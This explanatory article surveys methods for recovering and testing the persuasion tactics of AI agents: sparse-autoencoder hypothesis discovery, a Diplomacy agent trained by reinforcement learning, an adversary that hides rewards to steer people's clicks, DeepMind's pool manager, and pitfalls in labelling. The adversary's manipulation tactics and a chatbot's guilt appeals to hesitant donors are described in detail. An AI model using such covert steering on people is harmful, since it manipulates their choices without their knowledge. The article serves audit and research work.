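Neither approach shows that a feature caused the response. Fong and Grimmer's 2023 paper shows that assigning whole texts to people at random isn't enough to isolate one feature's effect, because texts that share one feature often share others. In their invented example, negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout by 8 percentage points, but comparing people who saw negative advertisements with people who saw others gives an estimate of 10.7 points, because the two kinds also differ in how often they discuss policy. A discovered feature is therefore only a candidate cause, which an experimenter still has to test by adding it to otherwise identical messages.

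### Sparse autoencoders and language models as sources of hypotheses

Since at least 2022, researchers have used statistical methods to find patterns in text and language models to name them. In the simplest version, they show a model some successful and unsuccessful texts and ask what distinguishes them, but a model can consider only a few examples at a time.

The method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole dataset. It starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A single number in an embedding rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, converts each embedding into another list in which almost every entry is zero, while keeping enough information to rebuild the original. Each entry in the new list tends to be active only for texts that share one recognisable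 idea. A regression then picks the entries that best predict the response. For each of these, a language model compares texts in which the entry is strongly active with texts in which it is weak and describes the difference, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked".

The name may not match the entry exactly, and Movva and colleagues worked out how much this can matter. Let S be the difference in average response, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with a feature and texts without it. S for the name differs from S for the entry by at most

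ε = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the feature).

Precision and recall measure how well the texts marked by the name match those where the entry is active. The denominator is the share of texts without the name or the share without the entry, whichever is smaller. Suppose an entry has S = 0.20 and is active in 10% of texts, and its name marks just as many with 95% precision and recall. Then ε is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so the name's S is at least 0.14. With 70% precision and recall, ε would be 0.33, and the name might predict nothing.

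They tested the method on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, with 20 hypotheses for each. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were still significant on data they had set aside, compared with 20 to 24 for each of three rival methods. Some of the failures may have been duplicates, because the test measured whether each hypothesis added anything to the other 19.

The headlines come closest to experimental evidence on people. The website Upworthy had randomly shown its readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. Headlines that mentioned surprise got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. But Upworthy randomised whole headlines, so a headline with a question could differ from its rival in other ways too. Movva and colleagues did not run a new experiment that added or removed only the question.

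A sparse autoencoder can also pick out differences unrelated to influence. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the replies of several chatbots. The differences it reports include conduct, such as closing with an offer of further help, as well as corrupted characters, punctuation and the marks that set off computer code.

Differences in topic or length cause similar trouble. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of speeches about national parks, which predict a politician's party only because public land is unevenly spread across the states. Their method compares texts within groups that the researcher chooses, such as speeches on the same policy area. They tested it by planting known differences in a collection of bills and making the relevant topics rare.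 Their method's hypotheses scored 0.73 out of 1 for similarity to the planted differences, against 0.39 for the ordinary version.

The charity could use the same idea to compare replies of similar length, in case training only made the agent wordier. It could also compare donors who began the conversation in similar moods. If guilt raises gifts from willing donors and lowers them from hesitant ones, the two effects could cancel out, and a search that ignored the groups would find nothing. Xu and colleagues handle such reversals with a second version of their method, which looks for features whose effect depends on the group.

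### Discovery on an agent trained by reinforcement learning

Yan and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent by reinforcement learning against other language models, then applied sparse autoencoders and language-model summaries to it. They looked for features that became more or less common as training went on, rather than features that predict people's responses. The charity would want to make the same comparison between its agent's early and late transcripts.

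A sparse autoencoder built for a separate language model picked out features in the agent's messages, and the researchers grouped related ones. As training progressed, the agent increasingly spoke as Napoleon, using royal titles. Other features that changed with training included dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" and switching languages mid-conversation. The method also found the duplicate messages, along with duplicate entries in the agent's private diary. The diary entries earned no reward, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewarded habit of duplicating messages had spread to them.

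The hypotheses that experts found most helpful did not always help in recognising the behaviour. Three experts gave their highest helpfulness ratings to the hypotheses from language-model summaries. But when language models had to say which of two short passages came from later in training, only 3 of 14 summary hypotheses made them significantly more accurate, compared with 26 of 29 from the grouped features. Results with 32 human volunteers varied widely. Knowing about the imperial role-play raised their accuracy by 35 percentage points, while knowing about the language switching lowered it by 28, partly because some of the passages contained no foreign words. The summary hypotheses may have done poorly partly because they describe strategies that unfold over a whole game, while the test passages were short.

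Yan and colleagues also instructed an untrained model to use ten of the discovered behaviours, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report this gain as clearly significant. However, they describe ten games in each condition, and if the spread they give is a standard deviation, the gain is borderline significant. They gave the model all ten behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which ones helped. The opponents were language models rather than people.

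No published study appears to have used any of these methods to find the tactics of an agent trained by reinforcement learning to persuade people, and then tested those tactics on people one at a time. Fong and Grimmer's Hong Kong experiment tested politicians' arguments on people one at a time, and Yan and colleagues applied one of these methods to an agent that negotiates in a game.

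## How are tactics recovered from an agent that acts without words?

Some agents influence people without writing anything, by setting prices, ranking search results or deciding when someone gets a reward. Their records contain only numbers and choices, so coders have no sentences to label and can learn little from a single action. When an online shop's agent offers a discount, it may be rewarding a loyal customer or trying to keep one who is about to leave. To know which, researchers have to find out when the agent offers discounts and when it doesn't.

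Researchers can recover tactics from an agent that acts without words because they can run its trained policy as often as they like, including in situations they have made up. Two research teams have done this with agents that they trained on simulated people and then tried on real ones. One agent works against the people it deals with, and the other works in their interest.

### An adversary that decides where the rewards are

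Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an agent (the "adversary") to get people to click on one of two squares, the target, as often as possible. Each participant clicks on the left or right square 100 times. Before each click, the adversary decides whether each square holds a reward on that trial. Participants then see the outcome only for the square they chose, which is a smiley face if they earned a cent and a sad face if they didn't.

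The adversary could make people prefer the target square simply by rewarding only that square. To prevent this, the task requires each square to hold a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, a rule taken from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The two squares are equally good overall, so the adversary can create a preference only through the timing of rewards.

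Dezfouli and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. They fitted a small neural network with a memory to the choices of 484 people who had already done the task without an adversary. Given a history of clicks and rewards, this "learner model" predicts how likely a person is to choose each square next. It is the simulated user.
2. They trained the adversary on the learner model, with one point of reward for every simulated click on the target.
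3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The learner model followed each person's real clicks, and the adversary used the model's memory to place the next rewards.

The 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test. They also raise a more general risk that an adversary may push the learner model, which was trained only on ordinary sequences of rewards, into situations where it predicts people badly.

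There was no control group, and the result was compared with 50%, the share one might expect from the equal budgets. Even a crude schedule might have beaten 50%, so the result shows that the adversary as a whole worked but not how much its finer timing contributed.

### How the adversary hides rewards

Dezfouli and colleagues recovered the adversary's tactics by running it against the learner model again and plotting its rewards against the model's predicted chance of clicking the target. Its main tactic was to put rewards in the target when the player was likely to click it, and in the other square when the player was unlikely to click that square.

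If a person has a 90% chance of clicking the target on the next trial, they have only a 10% chance of finding a reward placed in the other square. If the adversary could place all 25 of the other square's rewards at such moments, the person would find two or three of them on average, whereas someone who clicked at random would find 12 or 13. The person would reasonably conclude that the other square rarely contains a reward.

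People can't see the hidden rewards that influence them, just as readers can't see a news article's one-sided selection of facts. The adversary's log shows these rewards if it records both the ones people found and the ones nobody found.

The simulated games also showed some supporting tactics:

- **A strong start.** The adversary rewards the target many times in a row until the player prefers it.
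- **Thinning out.** It then rewards the target only some of the time. This saves rewards for later and hardly changes the player's choices.
- **Winning back.** When the player clicks the other square, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often.
- **Exploiting a habit.** One simulated player tended to return to the target after finding nothing in the other square. The adversary put the other square's rewards on exactly those trials.

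Dezfouli and colleagues illustrate these tactics with two simulated games. They don't report how often the adversary used each tactic, either in simulation or with the 157 people, and they didn't test any of them separately. A simulated player may also have habits the adversary can exploit that real people seldom have, such as strict alternation. The logs from the human sessions would show whether people had those habits.

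The tactics an adversary learns depend heavily on the simulated player it trains against. The researchers trained a second adversary on players simulated with Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. This adversary gave the target only a few rewards in the first half of the game and held back the other square's rewards until late. Q-learning players chose the target 73.4% of the time against it, but the learner model fitted to people did so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on that fitted model got simulated Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. Tactics taken from the Q-learning adversary would therefore have been a poor guide to influencing people.

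Two further experiments show that some policies are easier to summarise than others. In a trust game, participants invested money with an adversary over ten rounds. Each investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. The version trained to earn as much as possible paid back generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. In the other experiment, people pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, and 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the shapes in random order. This adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person, so one curve, the share of rare shapes at each point in the task, describes nearly everything it did. An experimenter could test that curve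 without running the adversary.

### A hand-written rule in the same task

A short rule written by people has done about as well in the two-square task as the trained adversary. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) bases its rule on the idea that people like regularity. The program rewards every second click on the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that there is always a pattern to discover. If the person clicks the other square, the pattern stops until they return. The other square holds rewards only on trials when the target also holds one, or at the end.

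In Dan and Loewenstein's competition, 262 people played against this program and chose the target 69.8% of the time. The adversary reached 70%, but in a separate experiment with different participants, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that this much influence in this task doesn't require a neural network.

The rule also hides rewards, although nobody copied that from an agent. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who clicked the other square less often found fewer of its rewards and so had less reason to go back. They think the pattern started the circle, but they concede that their study can't separate the possible psychological causes. The study also can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding rewards. That would take an experiment in which both groups get the same pattern on the target, but the other square's rewards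 are hidden for one group and scattered at random for the other. The budget makes such tests awkward, because any reward that isn't hidden has to go somewhere else, and moving it may weaken another tactic.

The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), found in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that reward schedules based on quantitative models of choice worked best, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their hand-written rule beat every other entry. The two results probably come from different tracks, since the competition had one for schedules fixed in advance and another for programs that react to each click.

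Earlier simulations by Dan and Loewenstein suggest how much reacting to the player matters. Against a simulated Q-learner, putting all the target's rewards first and all the other square's rewards last produced 55% target choices. The best fixed schedule they found by optimising against the Q-learning model produced 64%, and a neural network that reacted to each choice produced 70%.

### Studying the people instead of the agent

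Researchers who can't access an agent's policy may still be able to study its effect on people. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues analysed behaviour in a two-option choice task and a task with common and rare signals, the same two kinds of task that the adversaries above faced. They fitted networks with just four memory units to the behaviour, small enough to map how a preference changes after each outcome.

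The researchers looked in particular for fixed points. If someone keeps clicking one square and finding nothing, their preference drifts with each miss until it reaches a level that further misses no longer change. That level is a fixed point. On a log-odds scale, where zero means no preference, the fixed point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary, which corresponds to the chance of choosing a particular square rising from about 44% to about 75%.

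George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes how people respond in general rather than steering them trial by trial. If so, "winning back" may matter less than tactics that shape a person's expectations, such as rewarding the target heavily at first and then less often. This conclusion is an inference from fitted networks, and an experiment that switched each tactic on and off would test it directly.

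People also differed in how easily the adversary moved them. A person's fixed point beforehand predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, and the 36% who resisted had almost no preference initially. A tactic's average effect could therefore hide a large effect on some people and none on others.

George and colleagues propose an audit based on these results. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour, find its fixed point, and flag users whose fixed point lies outside the normal range. The audit could show that something is steering people, but an option that had actually improved might cause the same drift. It also wouldn't identify which tactic to test.

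### An agent trained to keep a shared pool going

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned an agent's policy into a formula in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025). They had groups of four people play an online game with a shared pool of 200 "flowers". In each round, a manager divides flowers among the players, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. The returned flowers grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can't hold more than 200. If the manager hands out everything, players must return about 71% of it to keep the pool the same size. Each player earns more in the short run by keeping everything, but the game ends if everyone does so.

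The simplest managers use a fixed formula. With Rₜ for the size of the pool in round t and cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ for what player i returned in the round before, player i's offer is

eᵢ,ₜ = w · Rₜ/4 + (1 − w) · Rₜ · cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ / Σⱼ cⱼ,ₜ₋₁

Each player receives a mix of an equal share and a share proportional to the player's fraction of what all four returned. The number w sets the mix, from 0 (all proportional) to 1 (all equal).

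The two extremes, equal and proportional shares, both did badly with people. Equal shares let players keep everything at the others' expense, and the pool usually collapsed. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing once got nothing from then on, so they could never return anything again. The pool lasted all 40 rounds in 60% of the proportional games, but never with all four players still taking part.

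Koster and colleagues then trained an agent to be the manager. They made virtual players by fitting neural networks to several hundred human games, and rewarded the agent for the total these players took home. In games with new human groups, players earned more under the agent than under any of the fixed formulas. The pool lasted in 65% of the agent's games, and in more than half of those all four players were still taking part.

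The virtual players predicted people's results closely, unlike the learner model in the two-square task. This may be because Koster and colleagues had collected human games under a wide range of formulas and early versions of the agent, so the virtual players had learned from situations like those the finished agent would create.

### How the team worked out what the agent was doing

The agent received the size of the pool, the previous offers and the amounts that players had returned. Koster and colleagues used four methods to study how its offers depended on these inputs.

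First, they plotted how unequal its offers were against the size of the pool. The agent shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

A plot of that kind can mislead, because a full pool usually means that everyone has been generous, and generous players may deserve equal shares anyway. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues therefore also gave the agent false readings of the pool while it played with virtual players, multiplying the true size by factors from 0.1 to 6, as they describe in the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). When the reading was 90% too low, the agent behaved much like the proportional formula. When the reading was too high, it shared more equally. Only the reading had changed, so the size of the pool itself was influencing the offers.

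Koster and colleagues next used lagged regressions to relate the offer a player received in one round to what that player returned in each round from four before to four after. Under the proportional formula, only the previous round matters. The agent's offers were most strongly linked to returns in the same round, which players choose after seeing the offer. The researchers take this to mean that the agent uses generous offers to coax players into returning more. Part of the link may arise simply because players can't return more flowers than they receive.

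Finally, they measured how long players went without an offer. The proportional formula shut people out permanently. When a player had kept everything, the agent typically withheld offers for one to five rounds, then made a more generous offer to bring them back.

### From the agent's policy to a formula

These findings suggested a rule: share in proportion to what people return while the pool is low, and share equally once it has recovered. Koster and colleagues wrote it by letting w depend on the pool:

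w = (R/200)ᵏ

Of the many values of the exponent k tried on the virtual players, earnings were highest with k = 22. An exponent that large keeps the sharing almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows the formula's offers to two players, one who returned nothing in the last round and one who returned half of the group's total.

| Pool | w | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to the player who returned half |
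|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 74.9 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so anyone who receives less than one is out for that round. Under this rule, a player who returned nothing stays out until the pool climbs back to about 170. The rule shuts out players who keep everything and later readmits them, much as the agent did, without any instruction to punish or forgive. With a smaller exponent, they would come back sooner, but the offers they received would be too small to be useful.

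The team picked k to maximise the players' earnings, not to copy the agent's offers as closely as possible. The formula is therefore a simple policy that the agent inspired, and it may work partly for different reasons than the agent does.

### The rule against the agent

Koster and colleagues compared the rule, the agent and the proportional formula on new people, with 40 groups of four for each. Players earned more under the rule and the agent than under the proportional formula, and earnings under the rule and the agent did not differ significantly. The rule also spread earnings more equally than the agent. The experiment shows that the simple rule came close to the agent, but 40 groups are too few to rule out a modest difference in earnings.

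The same experiment comes close to testing a single tactic. The rule and the proportional formula differ only in w, which is (R/200)²² in the rule and always 0 in the proportional formula. Comparing them shows the effect of adding "share equally when the pool is nearly full" to an otherwise proportional policy. With this addition, players earned more, more of them stayed in the game, and their earnings were more equal.

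The comparison with the agent is harder to interpret, because players under the two formulas read a plain explanation of how the manager would behave, while players under the agent read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. People may have cooperated more with the rule because they understood it. To compare the policies alone, an experimenter would have to give every group equally informative instructions, or none.

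For a third experiment, the team fitted new virtual players to all the human games collected so far and trained a new agent on those players. This time, with 80 groups for each, people earned more under the agent than under the rule. The rule still led to more equal outcomes, and people preferred it. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again.

The retrained agent must therefore have been doing something useful that the formula leaves out. One candidate from the preprint is that the agents sometimes shut out players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the formula doesn't do. Koster and colleagues did not add this behaviour to the formula and test it, so nobody knows whether it accounts for the extra earnings.

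### Applying the method to other agents

The same approach should work for any agent whose inputs a researcher can change. Suppose the invented charity replaces its chat agent with one that only chooses the suggested amount on a donation page. The charity could proceed as follows.

1. **Probe.** It runs the agent on the same imaginary visitor many times and changes one input at a time. When the visitor's last gift goes from $5 to $50, the suggestion goes from $10 to $100. The time of day makes no difference.
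2. **Summarise.** It writes down the pattern, "the agent suggests twice the last gift", and checks how often the agent's real suggestions fit.
3. **Write the simplest rule.** The page suggests twice the last gift and ignores everything else.
4. **Test on new people.** A computer randomly assigns visitors to the agent, the rule, or a page that suggests the same amount to everyone.

Without the third group, which gets the fixed amount, the charity could learn that the rule matches the agent but not whether either raises donations. If the rule beats the fixed amount and comes close to the agent, doubling probably accounts for most of the agent's effect. If the agent does clearly better than the rule, the charity may have missed a tactic and should go back to probing. If all three do equally well, doubling probably earned reward only in the simulator.

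An agent becomes harder to probe as its inputs multiply. The pool manager took nine numbers as input, and its memory of earlier rounds made probing harder still. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of agents that learn to set taxes, run auctions and share out resources, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that the flexibility of deep networks often makes them harder to understand.

A chat agent has far more possible inputs, because a donor can say anything, but the charity can still edit conversations to test it. It could replace a hesitant donor's reply with a willing one and check whether the agent still makes the guilt appeal. This would help show whether hesitation triggers the appeal, while labeling transcripts would show only that guilt appeals usually follow hesitation.

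## Can labelled transcripts be trusted to show which tactics work?

Researchers can compare labelled transcripts that contain a tactic with those that don't. If people donate less often when the agent uses guilt, guilt seems to backfire. This comparison needs no new participants, but it can mislead because coders make mistakes, and even a correctly labelled tactic may be a response to how the conversation was already going.

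### Measuring agreement between coders

A common way to check labels is to have two coders label the same passages separately and count how often they agree. This count is misleading for a rare tactic. Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 replies by the invented charity's agent. Each marks 50 as guilt appeals, but only 20 replies are marked by both. The coders still agree on 94% of the replies, mostly because there are 920 that neither marked.

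| | Coder B: guilt | Coder B: no guilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: guilt | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Coder A: no guilt | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The coders agree on 940 of 1,000 replies, or 94%. But coder B marks only 20 of the 50 replies that coder A marks as guilt appeals, and a coder who never marked anything would agree with coder A 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

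κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both coders marked replies at random. By chance, both would mark a reply 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so pₑ = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. The coder who never marks anything gets a kappa of 0. If each coder had marked half of the replies, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

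Krippendorff's alpha does the same job by counting disagreements:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The coders disagree on 6% of the replies (Dₒ) and would disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% by chance (Dₑ), so alpha is also 0.37. Researchers use alpha when they have more than two coders, when some coders skipped passages, or when some disagreements are worse than others, as on a rating scale.

Wang and colleagues reported an alpha above 0.70 for every category in PersuasionForGood. Their four coders reached this level of agreement after two rounds of practice on five conversations, then labelled the rest separately. Personal stories appear 91 times in the 300 labelled conversations, so five conversations would contain one or two. So few cases are weak evidence of how reliably the coders recognised personal stories elsewhere.

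High agreement also doesn't prove that labels are right, because coders can share a mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models both answered a benchmark question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another. Both figures were roughly double the baseline rate or more. Errors coincided more often between more accurate models.

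Comparing a model's labels with a person's is better, but published checks of this kind are often small. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, used GPT-4.1 to label debates between people and a chatbot with the ten PersuasionForGood tactics. One author reviewed the labels on 100 messages and put their accuracy at 73.3%. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had a model label the tactics of three persuasive chatbots, and one author judged 88% of 210 labels correct. Both reviewers checked labels the model had already assigned, and people probably accept a plausible label more often than they would choose it themselves.

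### Three language models label the same donation conversations

The recoding of PersuasionForGood with 41 tactics shows how much labels can vary. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three language models from different developers (Qwen3, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4) label all 10,600 persuader messages in the 1,017 conversations. For each message, a model received up to five earlier turns and the definitions of all the tactics. It chose a broad group, such as appeals to morality or to authority, and then one tactic within that group. Greetings and other routine talk had their own labels.

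Agreement fell as the labels became finer:

| What the models had to decide | Cohen's kappa, by pair of models |
|---|---|
| Persuasion or routine talk | 0.66 to 0.75 |
| Which group of tactics | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Which tactic | 0.38 to 0.54 |

Raw agreement on the broadest question was 84–88%, which looks much better than the kappas. All three models chose the same tactic for only 34% of the messages. An expert reviewed 100 of the machine labels and accepted 84. Most of the rejected labels confused similar tactics, such as an emotional appeal and an appeal to empathy.

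Guilt was the only one of the 22 tactics common enough to test that had a significantly lower donation rate. Qwen3, the main coder, labelled 104 conversations as using guilt, and 32.7% of the potential donors in them gave something, compared with 56.0% in the other 913. Mistral-Small-3.2 gave that label to 35 conversations and Phi-4 to 36, with nearly the same gaps in donation rate, 23.0 and 23.9 points. But only 16 conversations received the guilt label from all three models.

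Petrova and colleagues take the steady gap as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the coder. They may be right, because each model could have caught a different part of the same real pattern. But the models also saw the earlier turns, so a donor's reluctance may have led them to label a borderline message a guilt trip. The label would then partly reflect reluctance, and reluctant donors give less whatever the persuader writes.

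In the 63 conversations where only Qwen3 found guilt, the donation rate was 30.2%, no higher than the 37.5% in the 16 conversations that all three models picked out. If Qwen3 had been marking conversations at random, the rate should have been close to 56%. Either these conversations contain guilt that the other models missed, or Qwen3 makes mistakes more often in conversations that are going badly.

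The broad groups of tactics accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in who donated, whichever model did the labelling. Adding the potential donor's mood and interest during the conversation raised the figure to about 8%. Both figures are pseudo-R² values, which measure how much better a statistical model predicts yes-or-no outcomes than the overall donation rate does.

Tactics could still matter despite the low figure. Guilt can't be seen separately at this level because its group also includes moral appeals and appeals to values, and 72% of the conversations contain something from that group. Persuaders used four or five tactics per conversation, but the analysis recorded only whether each group appeared, not how often, when or how well persuaders used it. Labelling errors probably weakened the associations further.

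### What labelling errors do to a comparison

We can calculate the size of this weakening. Suppose a tactic occurs in 10% of 1,000 conversations and raises the donation rate from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that a coder flags 80% of the conversations that contain the tactic and 5% of those that don't.

| | Contains the tactic | Doesn't contain it | Total | Share containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
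| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |

Both the flagged and the unflagged conversations include some that used the tactic and some that didn't. If d is the tactic's true effect, the donation rate is 50% + 0.64d among the flagged conversations and 50% + 0.023d among the rest. The difference is 0.617d, so a true effect of 10 points appears as about 6.2 points, even though the coder labels about 93.5% of the conversations correctly. Most of the loss comes from the 45 false flags, which make up more than a third of the flagged group.

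The rarer the tactic, the worse this gets, because there are more conversations to flag wrongly and fewer real cases to find. With the same coder and the same true effect of 10 points, the apparent effect depends on how common the tactic is:

| Share of conversations with the tactic | Apparent effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7 points |
| 10% | 6.2 points |
| 1% | 1.4 points |

If the charity ranked its tactics by apparent effect, it would put the common ones first even if all of them worked equally well.

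These calculations assume that the coder's errors are unrelated to whether the person donated. Suppose instead that, among conversations without the tactic, the coder wrongly flags 2% of those that ended in a donation and 8% of those that didn't. The coder still catches 80% of the real cases, and the average false-flag rate is still 5%. If the tactic has no effect and half of all people donate, the flagged group contains 49 donors out of 125 (39%) and the unflagged group 451 out of 875 (52%). The tactic would then appear to lower the donation rate by about 12 points.

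Errors of this kind are easy to make. A coder who reads the whole transcript knows how it ended, and that may affect the labels. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label both the tactics in the debates and the points where someone's position changed. They found that positions were most likely to change in exchanges where participants told personal stories. But a model that mistakes a heartfelt message for a personal story may also wrongly see a change of mind after it, and together these errors would create a false link between personal stories and changes of mind.

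Labelling errors can exaggerate an effect, although many researchers believe they can only make it look smaller. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, explain that random errors can only shrink the effect in a regression with one explanatory variable, but can exaggerate it when there are several. For example, if the charity's agent tends to use guilt and fear in the same conversations and the coder misses some of the guilt, a regression on both tactics will assign part of guilt's effect to fear.

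TeBlunthuis and colleagues show the problem in 448,000 comments on news sites, using a program that detects toxic comments. Its labels matched those of human coders 92% of the time, but it too often labelled comments toxic when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to the program's labels, but the human labels showed no relationship between likes and toxicity. Only one of 48 published studies that used such programs had corrected for errors.

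*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of language models for labelling text in research. The study used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Using model labels led to missed effects more often than false ones, and wrong conclusions were most common when results were near the significance threshold. Models have improved since, but better accuracy alone may not solve the problem, because differences in accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

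### Correcting machine labels with a few expert ones

A charity that can't afford to have experts label every conversation can have them label a random sample and use it to correct the rest. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe one such method, design-based supervised learning, which Egami had published with other colleagues in 2023. A simplified version works like this:

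1. A language model labels all 1,000 conversations, with 1 for guilt and 0 for no guilt.
2. A computer picks 200 of them at random, and experts label these without seeing the model's labels.
3. The charity computes a corrected label for every conversation and uses it in place of the model's label.

The corrected label is

m + (r/π)(e − m)

where m is the model's label, e is the expert's label, r is 1 if an expert checked the conversation and 0 if not, and π is the chance of being checked, here 0.2. Conversations that nobody checked keep the model's label. A false flag that an expert catches becomes 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4. That number makes no sense as a label for one conversation, but it cancels out four similar false flags that nobody checked.

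In the example where a useless tactic appeared to lower donations by 12 points, the model flagged 49 conversations that ended in a donation, of which 9 were false flags, and missed 10 real cases. On average, the corrections bring the total to 49 − 9 + 10 = 50 for these conversations and 76 − 36 + 10 = 50 for those without a donation. Half of the people who met the tactic gave, the same as everyone else, so the false effect disappears.

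The full method also trains a model on the expert labels to predict the correct label for each conversation, which makes the estimate more precise. Because the experts check randomly chosen conversations, the estimate is correct on average, whatever kind of mistakes the language model makes. But a sample of 200 conversations would contain only about 20 with the tactic, so a different 200 could give a noticeably different estimate.

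Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared this method with prediction-powered inference on four sets of texts. Both were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. With more, design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the result from expert labels for every text, but on one set it did worse than using the expert sample alone. They tested only labels for the outcome, whereas tactic labels describe the supposed cause. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind brought false positives down to the expected rate, but the share of real effects that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

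*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts label 5–10% of the texts. For PersuasionForGood that would be 50 to 100 conversations, of which perhaps 5 to 10 would contain guilt, so labelling a fixed percentage may give too few examples.

The experts can use their time better by checking likely cases more often, as long as the researcher knows each conversation's chance of being checked and that chance is never zero. In Petrova and colleagues' data, at least one of the three models found guilt in roughly 115 conversations. Experts could check all of those and a random tenth of the other 900, or about 205 in total. Each correction in the random tenth would count ten times, and these corrections would mainly be cases the models missed.

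Experts disagree too, especially about guilt. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a way to handle this. Ordinary coders label the random sample, and a senior reviewer settles some of those cases, usually including many on which the coders disagreed. The reviewer's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the error of the estimate by 10–17% compared with using only the reviewer's decisions. The method treats the reviewer's label as correct, so it can't help if the codebook's definition of guilt is unclear.

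A charity with no experts could combine three or more language models. Egami and Shin use the pattern of the models' answers to estimate how often each one errs. A majority vote isn't enough, because the remaining errors can still be related to the outcome. Three models can give eight combinations of yes and no, and because the shares of these combinations add up to 100%, they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how common the tactic is, and each model's rate of catching real cases and of raising false alarms. The rates can vary with features of the text and with the outcome.

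The method assumes that once those features are taken into account, the models make their mistakes independently. Research on correlated errors suggests that models sharing training data or a prompt may not. Egami and Shin offer statistical tests that can reveal violations of this assumption when there are more than three models. The tests help, but a charity that can afford 200 expert labels can make fewer assumptions by using them.

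### Why perfect labels would not show what caused a donation

Even if every label were right, the charity's agent would still use guilt mostly on hesitant donors, which can make guilt appear to reduce donations when it increases them. For example, this could happen if the agent talked to 600 willing donors and 400 hesitant ones, even if guilt raised the donation rate by 10 points in both groups.

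| Donors | Conversations without guilt | Conversations with guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | 590, of whom 70% give | 10, of whom 80% give |
| Hesitant | 310, of whom 20% give | 90, of whom 30% give |
| All | 900, of whom 53% give | 100, of whom 35% give |

Guilt makes every kind of donor more likely to give, yet conversations that use it end in a donation 18 points less often. Persuaders turned to guilt when people were already reluctant, so the table makes guilt look like the cause of the reluctance. This reverse causation could account for much of the 23-point gap in PersuasionForGood.

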